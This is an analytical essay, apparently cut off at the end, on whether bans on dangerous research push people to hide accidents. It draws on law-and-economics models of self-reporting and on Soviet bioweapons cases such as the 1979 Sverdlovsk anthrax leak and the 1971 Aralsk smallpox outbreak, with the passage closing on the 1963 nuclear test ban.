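# Do Bans on Risky Research Lead People to Hide Accidents?

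## How a ban could lead to hidden accidents

Governments, and sometimes scientists themselves, have banned or paused research they thought too dangerous or objectionable. A 1972 treaty, which most states have joined, bans biological weapons. Molecular biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and many countries have made cloning a human being a crime. In 2014 the United States government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Some people have proposed a similar pause on developing artificial intelligence.

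A common objection to bans is that they stop only some of the work and push the rest into secrecy. Researchers who continue in secret cannot report an accident without revealing the banned work. Accidents therefore go unrecorded, people exposed to whatever escaped get no warning, and other laboratories repeat the mistake. On this view, a ban could leave the public less safe than open research would, even counting the accidents that open research would cause.

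The objection to bans is that people under a ban hide their accidents, and that this hiding does more damage than the ban prevents. Evidence for the first claim doesn't settle the second, though people often present it as if it did.

### Kinds of rule and their effects

A prohibition, or ban in the strict sense, forbids an activity and penalizes anyone who does it. A pause, which scientists usually call a moratorium, is a halt meant to be temporary; researchers may adopt one voluntarily, or a government may impose it. The two are hard to tell apart when nobody says how the pause will end. In March 2019, after the reported birth of gene-edited babies in China, scientists and bioethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium on editing heritable human DNA until there was an international framework for it, as Yeager reported in *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline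 Editing*. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, preferred strict regulation. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes her objection that a moratorium is "of indefinite length" and offers no route to responsible use. Other prominent biologists thought that nobody could enforce a moratorium and that it was unclear who would have the authority to end it. These details matter for accident reporting because someone who admits to breaking a pause with criminal penalties risks much more than the damage to their reputation they would risk under a voluntary one.

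A funding ban denies public money to an activity without making it illegal. Mother Jones' *Regulating the Researchers* (1998) describes such a ban on human embryo research in the United States. The fertility specialist James Grifo could not get federal grants, so he paid for research with fees from a clinic he ran. Critics said that Congress, by withholding the money, had handed oversight to private entities. Defenders answered that public money amounts to a stamp of approval. A researcher in Grifo's position can report an accident without confessing to a crime, but may no longer have a funder who would ask about accidents.

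Licensing restricts an activity to those who hold a permit and meet its conditions, which can include a duty to report accidents.

Any of these rules may reduce the activity, which is normally the aim. It may also cause displacement, where the activity moves to a place, funder or organisation that the rule does not cover. For example, *Invasive Research on Non-Human Primates* describes Western researchers and companies that outsourced animal experiments to China, or moved there, and so worked under lower legal standards. One was the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis, who left his post as director of a Max Planck institute in Germany to co-direct a primate centre in Shanghai planned for about 6,000 animals. Such moves can happen openly because home governments seldom object. Skene (2007), in *Undertaking Research in Other Countries*, notes that countries rarely have laws to stop their nationals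 from doing abroad what they could not do at home.

Concealment means deliberately hiding an incident, or the activity itself, from those entitled to know. An incident here is an accident, exposure, leak or loss of containment, whether or not it harmed anyone, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Concealment is narrower than under-reporting, which is the gap between the incidents that occur and those that people report, whatever the reason. A technician who doesn't notice a torn glove, or who notices but finds the form too daunting to fill in, adds to under-reporting without concealing anything.

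### The decision to report

Suppose that a technician sticks herself with a needle that carries a dangerous virus. The director of the laboratory hears of it and must choose whether to tell the authorities. Let R be the expected penalty after reporting, C the penalty if the director conceals the accident and someone finds out, and q the chance that someone does. Concealment costs q × C on average, so it pays whenever

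q × C < R.

The table works this through for three cases. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| Case | R | C | q | q × C | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful work | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | Report |
| Banned work | 10 | 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 | Hide |
| Banned work, discovery likely | 10 | 12 | 0.9 | 10.8 | Report |

In a lawful laboratory, reporting an accident leads to an inspection and some awkward questions, while covering it up is a serious offence. Even a one-in-five chance of discovery is enough to make reporting the better choice for the director. Under a ban, reporting the accident means admitting to the banned research, so R rises to 10, and a cover-up adds only 2 to what the director already faces. The director would then report only out of conscience or concern for the technician.

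A government that wants to keep the ban and still hear about accidents can reverse the inequality in a few ways. It can raise q through verification, which means checking compliance without relying on the word of the people being checked. With these numbers, q must exceed 0.83, which is hard to achieve for work that fits into an ordinary-looking room. It can lower R through a safe harbour, a legal promise that a person who reports in good faith will receive less punishment or none. Aviation authorities use a version of this for pilots. Here R would have to fall from 10 to 2.4. It can also raise C, the penalty for the cover-up, but at q = 0.2, C must exceed 50, five times the penalty for the banned work.

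The penalty, R, includes lost grants, newspaper stories and the end of a project someone has spent ten years on, so it can be large even when the work is lawful. A laboratory rarely has a single decision-maker. The person who falls ill may be a technician, whose own R may be small if the law punishes only directors. The accident then stays hidden only if she also prefers silence. A criminal ban that covers everyone who took part removes this obstacle to concealment, because none of them could report the accident without confessing to an offence.

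### What economists have shown about self-reporting

The formula q × C comes from the economics of law enforcement. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, Stigler (1974) treated a punishment's deterrent effect, as a first approximation, as its size times its probability, so that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters as much as a $100 charge that is certain. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied what happens when offenders can turn themselves in.

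In their model, a person gains a private benefit from an act that harms others. The authority examines people with probability p and fines the guilty s, so an offender who stays silent expects to pay ps. An offender who confesses pays r and is not examined. People confess if r is no greater than ps, which is the condition for reporting given above with different letters. Kaplow and Shavell then set r equal to ps, so in Stigler's example anyone who confesses pays $100. The same people offend as before, because the expected payment is unchanged, but inspectors no longer need to examine those who have confessed. The authority gets the same deterrence for less money and learns who did what. The result also holds when acts cause harm only some of the time and people report the harm, as when a laboratory has an accident.

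For the banned laboratory in the table, this means the government could cut the penalty after a report from 10 to 2.4 and deter just as much banned work, because a director who hid the accident expected a penalty of only 2.4. Hidden accidents would then result from bans that don't lower the penalty for people who report, and a legislature could fix this without lifting the ban.

However, in the model the act is over by the time the offender decides whether to confess, whereas a research programme is still going. Reporting an accident in a banned programme ends the programme, so R should include its remaining value to the people running it. An amnesty can't make up for that loss unless it lets the work continue. A director who values the programme at more than 2.4 will therefore hide the accident even if the law promises no punishment.

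Kaplow and Shavell first assumed that people are indifferent to risk, that examinations never err and that collecting fines costs society nothing. They then relaxed these assumptions. If people dislike risk, the case for self-reporting is stronger, because confessing replaces an uncertain penalty with a known one. Mistaken examinations also increase the relative advantage of self-reporting. Administrative costs can weaken the case. If each offender is examined with probability p, an examination costs c and handling a payment costs d, self-reporting saves pc − (1 − p)d per offender, which is negative when examinations are cheap or rare enough.

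How much a confession saves the authority also depends on how it finds offenders. Police who watch a road for speeding save almost nothing when a few drivers confess, because they must watch the road anyway. When the authorities know that something has happened but not who did it, as with an outbreak of a rare disease in a city with several laboratories, one confession ends the search. The model implies that the discount for confessing should be largest before investigators have gathered much evidence.

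In practice, offenders often still don't report themselves, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest why. The reduction in punishment for self-reporting may be too small; they thought existing law often offered only a modest one, even when punishment was far from certain. People may misjudge the odds of being caught, or not know that they have broken a rule. Or they may know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. That last reason presumably matters most under a ban, because the people who continue banned work will tend to be those who think they can hide it.

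Other models qualify the result further. Arun Malik, working independently, published a model in 1993 that allowed for penalties that are costly to collect and monitoring that errs in both directions. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2007), in *Optimal Monitoring to Implement Clean Technologies When Pollution Is Random*, summarise his finding that self-reporting does not necessarily make regulation cheaper under those conditions, because sanctions themselves cost money. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, point out that the earlier models assumed many small competing firms. They show that in a market with only a few firms, the regulator's best policy under self-reporting may lead to more compliance or less, depending on the degree of competition and on whether inspection costs grow with the size of the firm. The assumption of many small firms fits a state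 weapons programme even less well.

Concealing a laboratory accident can make it worse. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, considered violations whose damage a firm can still limit by cleaning up. In that analysis, firms that report always clean up, while firms that don't report clean up only if an authority catches them. In a laboratory, cleaning up means treating the exposed technician, tracing her contacts and decontaminating the room. Rablen and Samuel credit Innes (2001) with the related point that self-reporting reduces what firms spend on avoiding detection. Under a ban, a laboratory might try to avoid detection by using unmarked premises and making sure its staff never talk to the local hospital.

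A ban can also defeat its own purpose if its penalties are too high. Stigler used the term marginal deterrence for the idea that a punishment discourages a worse offence only if it is heavier than the punishment for the lesser one. A thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal five thousand. If the law already imposes its maximum penalty on anyone who does the banned research, it cannot punish them further for hiding an accident, and C falls to the level of R. Any chance of escaping punishment then favours hiding. Stigler assumed that offenders compare expected punishments as they would compare prices, which fits a firm or a state laboratory better than a frightened individual. Lawmakers can avoid the problem by reducing the punishment for the basic offence, or by having the worse one pursued harder, which makes punishment more likely.

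The model of environmental enforcement in Stafford's *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* separates deliberate violations from inadvertent ones, which helps explain why bans are a hard case for all of this theory. In the model, the prospect of lenient treatment in future leads firms to disclose more inadvertent violations, though under reasonable conditions they may also begin to substitute self-policing for deliberate compliance. A spill at a licensed laboratory is usually just an inadvertent violation, but nobody at a banned laboratory can disclose an inadvertent spill without also revealing that the laboratory is deliberately breaking the ban.

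### When hiding outweighs the benefit of a ban

If a ban makes people hide their accidents, whether it also makes the world more dangerous depends on how much of the banned research continues.

Take 100 laboratories, again with invented numbers. Each has a 2% chance of an accident in a year, and each accident does one unit of harm, so the expected harm is 2 units a year. After a ban, the laboratories that continue in secret have a 4% chance of an accident, because they cannot consult outside safety experts or order equipment openly. Each accident does three units of harm, because nobody calls for help in time. A hidden laboratory therefore produces 0.12 units a year against 0.02 for an open one, six times as much. Seventeen hidden laboratories would do slightly more harm than the original hundred (2.04 units), and sixteen slightly less (1.92). The ban lowers total harm once it removes more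 than about 83% of the activity. (The match with the 0.83 in the reporting example is a coincidence.)

If secrecy makes accidents a times as frequent and m times as harmful, a ban lowers harm when the share of laboratories that continue is below 1/(a × m). If secrecy triples the harm of each accident but doesn't change how often accidents happen, the ban must close more than two-thirds of laboratories to lower harm. If secrecy makes accidents four times as frequent and ten times as harmful, the ban must close more than 97.5%. People who agree about the psychology of hiding can still disagree about a ban because they have different guesses about a × m or about how many laboratories would close.

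The calculation should also count laboratories that move abroad. Suppose that 40 of the 100 laboratories close, 50 move abroad and operate lawfully at the old accident rate, and 10 go into hiding. The home government can truthfully say that nine in ten laboratories within its borders are gone. But worldwide harm is 2.2 units, with 1.0 from the laboratories abroad and 1.2 from the hidden ones, which is more than before the ban. If the 50 had closed instead of moving, the total would be 1.2 units and the ban would be a success, even though the same number of laboratories would be hidden.

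The calculation leaves out any benefits of the research, which would count against a ban. It also uses averages, and for a pathogen that spreads between people, the average may depend almost entirely on one very rare and very bad accident. In that case, the number of laboratories matters less than whether the most dangerous few close.

### The difficulty of finding evidence

Official records alone cannot show whether a ban has prevented accidents or hidden them. In the example above, the open laboratories would have reported about two accidents a year. After the ban, the register would show none whether all hundred laboratories had closed or all had continued in secret and were having four accidents a year.

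Historians can mostly study only the cases in which concealment failed, because successful concealment leaves no data. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat, is famous because that explanation was eventually discredited. Such cases can show that people hide accidents under bans, but not how often, because nobody knows how many accidents stayed hidden or how many secret laboratories had none. The cases on record may also be worse than the typical hidden accident, since large accidents cause deaths that are hard to hide. However, a powerful state may be able to hide a disaster that a small company could not.

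Institutions also have reasons for secrecy other than a ban. Armies conceal lawful programmes from their enemies, companies hide failures from competitors and investors, and almost any institution prefers to avoid embarrassment. Sometimes pressure from a funder is enough. *The Chilling Effect* describes how the administrators of POPLINE, a publicly funded database at Johns Hopkins University, removed "abortion" as a searchable keyword after their federal funders raised concerns, although no law had forbidden research on abortion. So a hidden accident in a banned programme counts against the ban only if there is some reason to think the same people would have reported it had the work been legal.

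Reports made under a promise of leniency can over-represent minor violations. The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowers its punitive fines for firms that promptly disclose and correct violations they have discovered themselves, and it cites the policy's record as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations in those cases with the ones that ordinary EPA enforcement detected. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and they more often concerned failures in reporting and less often actual emissions. Firms may be disclosing minor violations and hiding serious ones, but the pattern could also arise if inspectors concentrate on serious violations and find them before the firms do. Either way, a rise in reports after a government offers leniency does not show that people are reporting the dangerous accidents.

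Toffel and Short (2011) report a more encouraging result in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. Firms that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, while regulators shifted enforcement effort away from them. But because these firms chose to come forward, they are a poor guide to how a firm with a hidden laboratory would behave.

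Hidden accidents can't be counted directly, so the useful evidence comes from comparisons, such as looking at the same institution before and after a ban. If it concealed accidents just as thoroughly when the work was legal, the ban did not create the habit, although it may have given people another reason to keep it. This comparison is weaker when other things change too. For example, a programme may grow, or a new government may open or close its archives.

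Comparing banned research with lawful but secret work, such as classified weapons research, makes it possible to separate the effects of illegality from those of secrecy. If lawful military laboratories hide their accidents about as often as banned ones do, then much of what critics blame on bans comes from secrecy, and legalising the work without opening it up would do little good. If the lawful laboratories report more, at least to their own superiors, then fear of confessing to a crime is the likelier explanation for concealment at the banned ones. The comparison has to distinguish between reports to officials and reports to the public, because a ministry may know about an accident that is hidden from people living nearby.

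Changes in the penalty for reporting come closest to a direct test of the inequality. When a regulator grants or withdraws immunity for people who report accidents, R changes while the activity stays legal. A jump in reports could still mean either more accidents or more candour, and governments tend to change such rules after a scandal, when everyone is paying closer attention than usual. A count that doesn't depend on the people reporting, such as one from hospital admissions, blood tests or instruments that detect leaks from outside the site, can distinguish more accidents from more candour.

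## Soviet biological weapons before and after the 1972 ban

The Soviet Union worked on biological weapons for more than forty years before a treaty forbade them and for about twenty years afterwards, so one can compare how the same government treated its accidents with and without a ban. Soviet officials hid accidents in both periods. The ban seems to have mattered most near the end, when a reforming government was deciding whether to admit to one of the accidents.

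### What the convention forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins of types or in amounts that "have no justification" for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes, along with the weapons to deliver them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons in war. As Tucker and Zilinskas (2002) point out in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, the Soviet Union therefore broke no international law by running a biological weapons programme before it joined the convention.

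The convention does not ban the organisms themselves, so a state may keep anthrax to test a vaccine. An outsider can't easily tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory without knowing how much anthrax it makes and why. A government whose weapons laboratory leaks can therefore admit the leak and say that the laboratory was doing lawful vaccine work.

The negotiators did not create a body to carry out inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask it for an explanation or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The chance of discovery, q in the reporting inequality, was therefore low from the start.

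The United States gave up its own offensive programme before the treaty opened for signature. President Nixon was under pressure over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. In November 1969 he renounced offensive biological research, limited further work to defence and promised to destroy the existing stockpiles. The convention did not bring about this decision, but it turned a policy that a later president could have reversed into a legal commitment.

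### The Soviet programme after 1972

Tucker and Zilinskas trace the Soviet programme to a secret 1928 decree. By 1971 it included several military institutes and an open-air testing ground on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. It was so well hidden that they found no firm evidence of an offensive programme in American intelligence assessments from the 1950s through the 1970s.

Shortly after agreeing to sign the convention, the Politburo ordered a large expansion of the biological weapons programme. The Council of Ministers and the Communist Party's Central Committee set up a new directorate within the defence ministry, known for secrecy by a post-office box number. The government also built a second programme, Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and had some 40 facilities. By the late 1980s, according to Tucker and Zilinskas, about 60,000 people worked across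 the programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union built the largest and most advanced biological warfare establishment in the world in the two decades after it endorsed the treaty.

The ban did not reduce biological weapons work in the Soviet Union and may even have encouraged it, since a weapon is worth more to a country whose main rival has given it up. The ban displaced much of the work within the country, from military institutes, which foreign governments would suspect, to laboratories that appeared to do drug research.

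The programme's civilian cover gave officials another reason to keep accidents quiet, because news of one could expose the whole programme. In 1988 Nikolay Ustinov, a scientist at Biopreparat's virus centre in Siberia, pricked himself with a contaminated needle and died. A colleague caught the same virus two or three years later and survived. A Russian medical journal published the second case in 1994, two years after President Yeltsin had acknowledged the programme and ordered it closed. A single article is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that people report accidents more readily when doing so no longer reveals a banned project.

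### The leak at Sverdlovsk

The worst known accident in the Soviet programme happened at Compound 19, one of the military institutes that predated both the treaty and Biopreparat. It stood in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals that was closed to foreigners. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from the compound and drifted over the neighbourhoods downwind. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines then ran as usual for several hours.

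Nobody told the city's doctors that they were treating anthrax. Eleven years later, Zenova (1990) interviewed several of them for *Military Secret*, published in the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta*. N. Bezrukov, who ran a resuscitation unit at Hospital No. 20, remembered patients arriving one after another with a diagnosis of pneumonia and dying on artificial respirators. The first six were buried in ordinary graves, with "bacterial pneumonia" recorded as the cause of death. The doctors and nurses, including one nurse who was pregnant, stayed at the hospital because they feared carrying the infection home. Human anthrax is not considered contagious, so they could have gone home.

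B. Zislin, the region's chief anaesthesiologist, telephoned the public health department and asked it to find out whether the military was responsible. Half an hour later someone called back and said everything was fine with the military. Another doctor told Zenova that the hospital staff had compared a map with the prevailing winds and drawn their own conclusion about Compound 19. Civilian and military officials then arrived. This doctor sat on the emergency commission that was supposed to manage the epidemic, but its members had no information, and when they asked questions, the officials politely and firmly advised them to keep quiet. Some of the doctors' other conclusions were wrong. Because most of the dead were men of about forty, Bezrukov came to believe that scientists had engineered the germ to kill people capable of carrying a weapon.

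Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the leak. According to the case list in Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, at least 21 people had died by the end of that day. Of the 66 deaths on the list, at least 27 were of people who first fell ill on 12 April or later. If Compound 19 had warned the hospitals on the day of the leak, those 27 people would have had at least ten days to start taking antibiotics. Some would probably have died anyway, and this assumes that the staff noticed the leak straight away. Still, the figures give a rough idea of how much worse secrecy can make an accident, whatever the reason for the secrecy.

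Once the authorities had a diagnosis, they took many public health measures without naming the source. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, fire brigades washed buildings and trees, and clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. The authorities also stopped vehicles entering the city from the south and burned uninspected meat, which did not help people who had already inhaled spores.

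### The tainted-meat account

On 13 April local newspapers began to warn readers about meat from sick animals. Zenova found that patients had started dying at Hospital No. 20 four days earlier. Sheep and cattle south of the city really were dying of anthrax, which made the official explanation hard to disprove at the time. Researchers later established that the same cloud had reached these animals.

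The KGB confiscated the hospital and public health records. Some men also came to the home of a woman who was among the first to die and tried to take her death certificate, which listed pneumonia as the cause. Her family refused to give it up.

The first report abroad appeared in October 1979 in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, and it was vague and full of rumour. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. When the United States asked Moscow in March 1980 what had happened, Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals, sold in breach of veterinary rules. A Soviet legal journal later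 described the conviction of two people for selling such meat.

*The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) summarises the Soviet case and is the source for the journal article. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing supporter of a ban on biological weapons, reviewed the evidence for the American government in 1980 and was left sceptical of the accident theory. In August 1986 he met four of the Soviet physicians in Moscow. The following month the Soviet health ministry gave foreign governments a fuller account, in which it attributed the outbreak to bone meal made from infected cattle. In April 1988 three Soviet physicians presented the account to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They reported 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 of the skin,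 with 64 deaths, and showed photographs from the autopsies.

Meselson judged the account plausible and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. CIA analysts called it a fabrication. They criticised, for example, the Soviet claim that so many victims were men partly because the head of a household always got the largest portion of meat. Milton Leitenberg, who later wrote a history of the programme with Zilinskas (2012), called the explanations of 1986 and 1988 "a consciously contrived fraud" (quoted in Chas Bartolome, *The 1979 Anthrax Leak*, 2022).

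Meselson had reasons for his mistake. The American case relied mostly on second-hand reports, and the agencies making it had also accused Soviet allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia, an accusation that did not hold up. His experience shows that people hiding an accident can mislead an independent expert by choosing which evidence the expert sees. The physicians' death toll was roughly right, but the stated cause was a lie.

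### How investigators traced the source

The official admission came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the outbreak. In February 1992 he privately told President Bush that an accident at a biological warfare installation had caused it. In May a Moscow newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". But he published no evidence, and the chairman of his own disarmament committee soon expressed doubt. As late as 1998 a Russian general told an interviewer that he had analysed three possible explanations and concluded that the most likely was sabotage meant to discredit the institute.

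The proof came from Meselson, who led a team to the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Without the confiscated records, the team had to reconstruct the epidemic from sources including a list of the dead that the government had compiled from KGB files to compensate families, the names on gravestones, and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with survivors and with relatives and friends of the dead. The team tabulated 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

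They knew the home and workplace of 66 of these 77 people, and worked out where each had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow zone that ran about 4 km from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Three of the others lived in that zone.

The movements of five victims and the wind direction pointed to Monday 2 April as the date of the release. The five lived and normally worked outside the zone, but had attended reserve training at an army base inside it, in classes that began that Monday. Weather records from the city's airport showed that, between the start of the classes and the first recorded illnesses, the wind had blown along the line of the zone only on that day. For the rest of April, the wind came from that direction in fewer than 2% of observations. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, the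 farthest 50 km from the facility.

The human and animal cases fell along a straight line downwind of a military laboratory. Contaminated meat could explain the illnesses but hardly that pattern. The autopsies also pointed to an airborne source, since tissue from the victims' chests showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

Meselson and colleagues estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, and wrote that they did not know what Compound 19 had been doing. American analysts thought the facility must have released pounds of anthrax. The amount matters legally because a tiny release could have come from the defensive research that the convention allows. Tucker and Zilinskas, like Alibek, say the compound was mass-producing anthrax for weapons. They also put the death toll higher, at 85 or more.

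### Accidents before the ban: Aralsk and Dugway

In September 1971 doctors in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, diagnosed smallpox, which the Soviet Union had not reported since 1961. Ten people caught it, and three of them, all unvaccinated, died. The authorities stopped almost all traffic in and out of the town and vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks. They did not tell the World Health Organization, although an international agreement required them to. The public abroad did not learn of the outbreak for thirty years, until a former Soviet health official described it in an interview and Tucker and Zilinskas published the secret medical report.

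Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, analysed that report for them and inferred that a weapons test had caused the outbreak. The first patient was a young fisheries scientist on a research ship that had sailed south of Vozrozhdeniye Island around 30 July. According to the official report, she had gone ashore at three ports and caught the disease at one of them. When Zelicoff telephoned her in 2002, she said women had not been allowed off the ship and she had fallen ill only after getting home, on 11 or 12 August. Smallpox symptoms usually appear 11 to 15 days after infection, so if her account is right, she was infected at the end of July, about when the ship passed the island.

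Zelicoff also relied on the interview with the former official, Pyotr Burgasov. Burgasov said that a smallpox test on the island had infected the woman and that Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had ordered silence about it. Burgasov's account is hard to assess because he was one of the three physicians who had presented the tainted-meat story in America.

Specialists disagreed about the report in the commentaries that Tucker and Zilinskas published alongside it. Jack Woodall, an expert on emerging diseases, noted that smallpox was spreading out of Afghanistan at the time and could have reached the Aral Sea ports along trade routes. He doubted that the virus could have survived the distance Burgasov gave between the island and the ship, and he saw no reason to trust Burgasov. Woodall concluded that the evidence could not decide between infection at a port and a weapons test. D. A. Henderson,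 a smallpox specialist, accepted that a test was a possible source but rejected Zelicoff's further suggestion that the strain was unusually dangerous. He thought it hard to explain why such a strain had made nobody else on the ship ill. Peter Jahrling, an American army virologist, found the case for a test compelling and pointed out that the woman's work had kept her on deck for long periods. Serguei Popov, who had worked in Biopreparat's laboratories, also thought the case well founded.

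Zelicoff and Woodall disagreed about what the Soviet government's silence showed. Zelicoff asked why the government, which had reported imported smallpox before, would hide an imported case this time. Woodall thought the silence proved nothing, because Soviet officials routinely failed to report epidemics of all kinds.

Which explanation is right matters little to the question of whether bans cause concealment. Soviet officials hid either an accident in a programme that was then lawful, if a test caused the outbreak, or an ordinary epidemic, if a traveller brought the disease in. But the United States and the Soviet Union had submitted identical drafts of the convention in August 1971, so an admission that autumn would have been awkward for Moscow even though no ban was yet in force.

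The United States Army had denied a weapons accident of its own three years earlier. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died in Skull Valley, Utah, shortly after an aircraft sprayed nerve agent in a test at the army's nearby Dugway Proving Ground. The weapon was chemical rather than biological, and no treaty forbade the test. The army at first denied any involvement, but within days a Utah senator's office released a Pentagon document describing the test. The army later paid compensation without formally accepting responsibility. Zenova's article on Sverdlovsk opens with the sheep deaths, quoting an American novel that a Soviet magazine had published in translation for its "antimilitarist orientation".

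The army's denial at Dugway began to lose credibility within days, whereas the Soviet government kept to its story about Sverdlovsk for nearly thirteen years and stayed silent about Aralsk for even longer. Dugway and Aralsk both happened before the ban, so the ban can't explain why Aralsk stayed hidden so much longer. Utah had ranchers who could demand compensation, newspapers that could print what they learned, and a senator with reason to embarrass the Pentagon.

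### How the treaty affected the concealment

The Soviet habit of hiding accidents predated the convention. Besides Aralsk, the government had covered up the 1957 nuclear waste explosion at Kyshtym, in the Urals, and for years it refused to release even ordinary health statistics. Military officers in 1979 would very probably have hidden a leak from Compound 19 even without the treaty. The doctors Zenova interviewed remembered military secrecy, and none mentioned international law.

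The treaty did make it riskier to admit an accident. A leak from a weapons laboratory would once have been an embarrassment, but now it was evidence that the Soviet Union had broken its word, and admitting it could have ended a programme that the leadership had just expanded. The government might have limited the damage by admitting an accident in vaccine research, which the convention allows. Officials at Compound 19 did say in the early 1990s that they had been working on a vaccine in 1979, but even then they denied knowing of any escape. They may have feared that any admission would bring requests to visit and questions about quantities, which the story about meat avoided. If so, the exemption for defensive research did little to make an admission safer, because a laboratory that was really making weapons could not risk the follow-up questions.

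The best evidence that the treaty prolonged the concealment comes from Kremlin documents that Hoffman (2010) published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and began describing the programme. By then Mikhail Gorbachev's government was publishing health statistics and had acknowledged the Kyshtym explosion. In January 1990 the foreign ministry circulated a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States.

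Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident at the compound and that an exchange would contradict Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the wording the next day. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still telling his American counterpart that "we have no biological weapons".

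Yazov's argument suggests that R, the penalty for reporting, grows each time a government denies an accident, because a later admission is also an admission of having lied. The simple version of the reporting inequality leaves this out. The treaty raised the penalty further by giving foreign governments grounds to keep asking, which forced Moscow to keep denying.

We can only guess how much the treaty prolonged the cover-up. The Soviet government admitted to the Kyshtym nuclear accident in 1989 and Yeltsin admitted to the Sverdlovsk leak in 1992, so the treaty might account for about three of the thirteen years. But the weapons programme was still running in 1990, and a government may keep a weapon secret whether or not it is legal. Secrecy also outlasted the programme, since Russian generals kept denying the leak after Yeltsin had admitted it.

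But the treaty also made outsiders more likely to investigate. Tucker and Zilinskas found no sign that American intelligence ever noticed the Aralsk outbreak. After the convention took force, an unexplained epidemic near a Soviet military laboratory was possible evidence of a violation, and Western governments pursued it for more than a decade. The leak was their first strong reason to suspect a breach, and they learned much of the detail from Pasechnik after he defected. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors formally protested, and in January 1991 Western experts made their first visits to the Soviet laboratories. Without a ban there would have been no breach to investigate, but the treaty was not the only reason the leak drew attention. Dozens of deaths in a large city are harder to hide than three in a remote port like Aralsk, and Soviet émigrés were ready to pass on the rumours.

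The programme continued after the leak. When Yeltsin, then in Sverdlovsk, learned that the military was developing biological weapons there, he went to see Andropov. By Yeltsin's account, Andropov telephoned the defence minister and ordered the facilities scrapped, but Yeltsin later found out that the laboratories had moved to another region. Wampler and Blanton describe a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which Moscow set up after the accident to replace the production lost at Sverdlovsk. American scientists and officials first saw inside it in 1995, when Kazakhstan was independent and could invite them.

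## Radioactive leaks under the nuclear test ban

Under the nuclear test ban of 1963, an accidental leak could itself be a violation, whereas the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was only evidence that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Other countries could also detect a radioactive leak from thousands of kilometres away, while the Convention had no inspectors or instruments. If concealment depends on the chance of discovery, governments should have admitted nuclear leaks more readily than biological ones. The American government did, up to a point. The Soviet government denied leak after leak, and the American government usually kept quiet about these denials even though it had evidence of the leaks.

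### What the treaty forbade

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, after years of protest about fallout. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions unless they cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state responsible, and this wording, quoted in the State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, makes no exception for accidents.

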